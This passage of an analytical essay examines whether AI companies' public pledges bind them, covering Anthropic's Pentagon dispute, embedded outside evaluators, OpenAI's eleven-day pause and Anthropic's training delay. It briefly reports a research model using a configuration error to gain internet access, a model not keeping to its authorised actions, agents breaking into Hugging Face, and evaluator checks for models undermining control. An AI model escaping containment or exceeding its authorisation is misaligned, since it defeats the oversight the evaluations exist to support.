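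The company thought AI was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons, and that no law yet covered its use in mass surveillance. The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its own tools. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, expands on this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

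After Anthropic refused, President Trump and Hegseth took three actions on 27 February and 3 March. They designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin recounted these actions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and called the record that the government submitted to justify them "slim".

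Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In March, Lin blocked the government's actions while the case continued, but still let the department stop buying Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith. Lin also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

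The other law covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly tells the government about its limits and then enforces them does not pose the kind of risk this law covers. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October. Krumins and Ligon (2026) listed the case as still open in November in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until Anthropic wins, the government can keep making contractors remove Claude from their federal work.

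The appeals ruling makes it more costly for a company to commit to restraint by training its models to refuse. Under the majority's reading, such training can be grounds for excluding the company from defence work. Patell and Guest suggested that a country could make a promise of restraint believable by building AI that reliably refuses to break it. To abandon a commitment of this kind, a company has to retrain the model, whereas it can waive a written policy with a signature.

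### How much the refusal cost

The contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. Anthropic has said government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 1.4% of the $14 billion annual run rate Anthropic reported that month.

The ban on contractors could have cost far more, because large defence suppliers also buy AI for their civilian work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the California court the government's actions could cost it billions in revenue. But in April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation and described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to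 block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

Both descriptions come from litigation, where Anthropic had reason to stress the damage. Its revenue more than doubled between February and April, so any loss is as hard to see as the effect of dropping the pause pledge. No accounts record the contractors that might have bought Claude but chose a rival. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warned of legal risk and disruption for contractors and subcontractors that rely on Anthropic's models, which gives a cautious buyer a reason to choose another supplier.

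The refusal also brought Anthropic goodwill. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but critics doubted that its wording guaranteed either. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance.

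This reaction should not be read as an audience cost, because OpenAI's critics objected to the agreement and its timing more than to a broken promise, and many of the people downloading Claude may simply have disliked the government's conduct. A chart of free apps also counts downloads, not revenue. Still, employees and consumers noticed an AI company's red line and acted in response, which few of them had done over the pause pledge that week.

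Some of Anthropic's support in court had little to do with AI. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) defended the company's right to criticise the government. In their *Unopposed Motion* (2026), the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT asked the Washington court to hear them in support of Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the appeals ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it creates uncertainty for contractors. These groups might have defended any company the government treated this way.

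### Did the red lines bind Anthropic?

Once the deadline was public, Anthropic could not have hidden a retreat. The two limits were short, and agreeing to "all lawful use" would plainly have removed them, so n and b were both close to 1. Hegseth's ultimatum therefore made giving in more damaging for Anthropic, because people would have seen the company do so under threat.

But publicity also increased the penalty for standing firm. According to Lin, the government punished Anthropic partly for arguing in public. An audience hostile to the pledge added to G, the gain from retreating, as politicians did when they threatened members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The largest American banks left that alliance, while Anthropic accepted the penalty and sued.

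The same managers dealt with the pause pledge and the red lines in the same week. Anthropic had publicised the pledge for more than two years and had used it to recruit people, yet gave it up. The clearest difference is that its leaders had stopped believing in the pledge but still defended both red lines on their merits. Their values are enough to explain why they refused the Pentagon's terms. Fear of losing researchers and an expectation of winning in court may also have contributed, but nothing on the public record shows that Anthropic would have accepted the terms if it had never stated its limits publicly.

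### Outside evaluators, promised and admitted

Amodei made a new kind of pledge on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and would check whether a company followed the practices it claimed. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

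Such evaluators would raise n for a company's other pledges, because somebody outside its management could see a breach. They could also make Altman's quick reply to Amodei commercially sensible. In a later essay, Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He wrote that rivals then became much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might name a practice to show they fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits want.

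OpenAI and Anthropic had both let outside researchers in before they promised to. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR began work inside Anthropic on 12 August. When the companies made their pledges in September, they were partly announcing what they were already doing, though they promised more access than OpenAI had given in its pilot.

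The evaluators and companies then negotiated the terms of that access. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms for METR that were close to what Amodei had promised (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

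| Arrangement | People and time | What they examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine control over them, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what employees say |
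| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Covers the tests OpenAI runs after a model's main training |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | The first assessment covers a single training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings |

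Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside the company, on how fast Anthropic was improving its AI. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

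OpenAI's arrangements are further from what its chief executive promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

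Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks only for independent assessment of safety controls, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The programme probably satisfies the accord but so far falls short of Altman's own wording. OpenAI similarly changed its earlier promise of computing power for safety research, from a share for one team to a share for the whole company.

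These evaluators are the best sign in any of the slowdown cases that a pledge had an effect. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. Reuters had reported the dispute over control earlier that week, and METR had published its own list of conditions the day before the announcement. METR was in a stronger position because Amodei had already said publicly what access it should have.

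Politics could also explain some of this movement. OpenAI signed the White House accord after Altman's pledge and before its agreements with the four groups. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, but the negotiations had begun by October, so the lawsuit can't have started them. The threat of a lawsuit might have encouraged OpenAI to finish them.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI slowed its work several times in 2026, and each time it could cite a reason other than a promise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two such reasons in August. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High in the company's framework.

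Two weeks later, OpenAI decided in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level and therefore required stronger safeguards. This is the most plausible case of a published red line influencing a decision at OpenAI. As Karnofsky said of Anthropic's old policy, a company that runs its own tests has a strong incentive to find that its model is below the threshold, but OpenAI found that Astra had reached it. However, SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its framework, and after the Hugging Face attack, few people would have believed a claim that its best model posed no unusual cyber risk.

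In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The incident is enough to explain the pause, because a company that has just found a weakness in its containment has a strong reason to fix it before continuing, even if it has made no pledge.

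Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October, so if OpenAI had resumed before completing the repairs, they could not have objected for three weeks. A pause inside a company is much harder to observe than a product launch, so a promise to pause is harder to enforce.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Withholding it protected the public as well as the customers who would have let it work inside their systems. OpenAI might have withheld any product likely to damage its buyers' property, and selling this one during several investigations would have been a poor commercial decision.

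### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not slow down on its own, because any wider pacing of AI development had to cover the whole industry. He also found that the company's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

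According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing and concedes that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies have legal reasons to describe every risk in a prospectus and to promise as little as possible. The filing is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic had bound itself to do, but weaker evidence of how it would act.

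Anthropic had already begun to slow down on its own. In the risk section, Tech Trenches found that the company had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Anthropic warned investors that such measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

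On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced publicly that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Nolan reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if the safety work was not satisfactory by then. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. According to Scripps News, it also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

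Amodei also added a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

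Tech Trenches makes the sceptical case that no outsider saw the original November date, none will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and updated versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. But the claim that nobody can check the dates may be too strong. Anthropic has agreed that METR can report on its practices, so METR could confirm the dates if its access continues and it chooses to look.

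The filing shows that Anthropic had chosen the delay by 26 October, before the Center for AI Safety's statement, the protest on the day of the listing and the weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. Those events may have affected the announcement but can't have caused the original decision. Amodei's September essay could have caused it if the company decided after the essay came out. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had good commercial reasons to protect its weights first, because their theft would give its most valuable asset to a competitor or a hostile government.

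### Why a 7% rise proves little

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening on 30 November, but this does not show that investors reward restraint. An event study needs a record of how a share normally moves, and Anthropic's had traded on only six days. The company's value had also fallen sharply, from about $1.76 trillion at its first close to about $1.3 trillion, by Scripps News's figure, at the time of the essay. That is an average fall of nearly 6% a day over the five trading days in between, so a 7% move was close to ordinary.

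Other news could have moved the price that morning. The encryption rumours suggested a major technical advance, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay.

The cost of waiting could easily be too small to detect, even with a perfect measurement. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the delay had wiped out all of its sales for six weeks, the loss would have equaled about 0.6% of the company's $1.3 trillion value. Delaying one future model should cost much less than that, unless it lets a rival take a lasting lead.

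Any competitive loss would be a loss of that lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when its revenue grew by 45%, but he mostly blames models that customers disliked, worries about data retention and the strength of Astra. Customers moving to Google or another rival would be clearer evidence of a competitive loss. The November delay could hardly have caused customers to leave yet, because the model whose training slipped would probably have been months from release even without the delay.

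The delay lasted only six weeks, and nobody has yet shown that it did Anthropic much harm, so it does not yet meet the test Mowshowitz set for admitting he was wrong about the company.

### Evidence that would isolate the pledge

Internal records from before each decision would best show whether a public pledge affected it, as Kennedy's recordings do for the Cuban missile crisis. The equivalent for an AI company would be a record of a meeting in which somebody wanted to release a model or accept the Pentagon's terms, and lost the argument because the company had publicly said it wouldn't. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make such documents public.

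Researchers could also compare how a company treats a danger its pledges cover with how it treats a similar danger they do not. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and kept cybersecurity. If it delays models that cross a published cyber threshold but releases models with equally worrying persuasive abilities on time, the framework is probably part of the reason for the delays. The comparison would be imperfect, since OpenAI may have dropped persuasion because its managers worried about it less.

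Anthropic's 14-day rule may be a cleaner test than any of its larger promises, because it is specific and no security incident prompted it. A competitor will probably release a strong model during one of these 14-day periods eventually, when Anthropic's managers would most want to use their own new model. If an embedded evaluator logged how the company used the model on each of the 14 days, outsiders could see whether Anthropic waited. They would also need to know what its managers wanted to do to tell whether the pledge made it wait.
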